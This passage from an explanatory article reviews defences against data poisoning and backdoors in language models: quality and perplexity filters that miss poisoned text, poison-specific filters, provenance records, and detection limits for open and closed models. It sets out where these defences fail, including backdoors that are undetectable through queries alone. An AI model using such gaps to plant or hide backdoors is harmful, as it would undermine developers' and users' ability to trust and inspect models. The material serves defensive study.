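The filters hardly distinguished poisoned text from clean text. A filter that removes high-perplexity text caused the entire 3.4-point loss for the reviews. The published pipelines don't include this filter.

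The study also tested text from Poison Fountain, a source of corrupted text for AI crawlers to collect. The widely used quality classifier behind DCLM-baseline, an open corpus, rated 42.6% of this text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. These filters rate how well text is written, so they can accept false or poisoned text that is well written.

Filters designed to catch poison may do better. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that its filter for multimodal data, such as images with captions, caught at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 test corpora. Three other filters caught 47%, 37% and 7% on average. Captioned images may be an easier case than plain text, because a defender can check whether the image and caption match. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier filter that removed words too closely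 associated with one label. That filter worked only for classification, because a model that writes text has no labels.

Even a filter that catches 90% of the poison may only force an attacker to submit ten times as many documents.

Developers can instead be selective about sources. Hu and colleagues suggest using more text from trusted publishers and giving less weight to anonymous web pages, though they didn't measure how much this would help. Provenance records, which list where each document came from and when, would also let a developer who discovered a trigger find the source that supplied it, remove everything from that source and train again. Such records can't show that a trusted site was free of poison when the crawler visited. A smaller, more carefully chosen corpus may also produce a weaker model.

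### Who can look inside

Developers have gained the most from this work. They can filter the data, compare the finished model with a clean one, run probes while customers use it, and retrain it if they find something. They still can't show that a model has no backdoor, and without the trigger they can't check whether removal has worked.

People who download an open-weight model usually can't see its training data, but they can now often find a short, fixed trigger that produces a fixed output, without having to understand the rest of the network. They can't yet reliably find triggers based on meaning, or triggers that cause subtle behaviour such as writing slightly worse code. The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that people were downloading in 2026. Downloaders can also fine-tune a model as a precaution,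 but they can't be sure that this has removed anything.

Someone who uses a closed model over the internet has no access to its weights or activations. Detecting backdoors may still be possible, since Reese and colleagues describe a test of backdoor detection on 125 language models, three of them closed. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors cannot be detected through queries alone. Users of a closed service can check what the model produces, for instance by reviewing an agent's commands before they run, but they have to rely on the provider to check anything inside the model.
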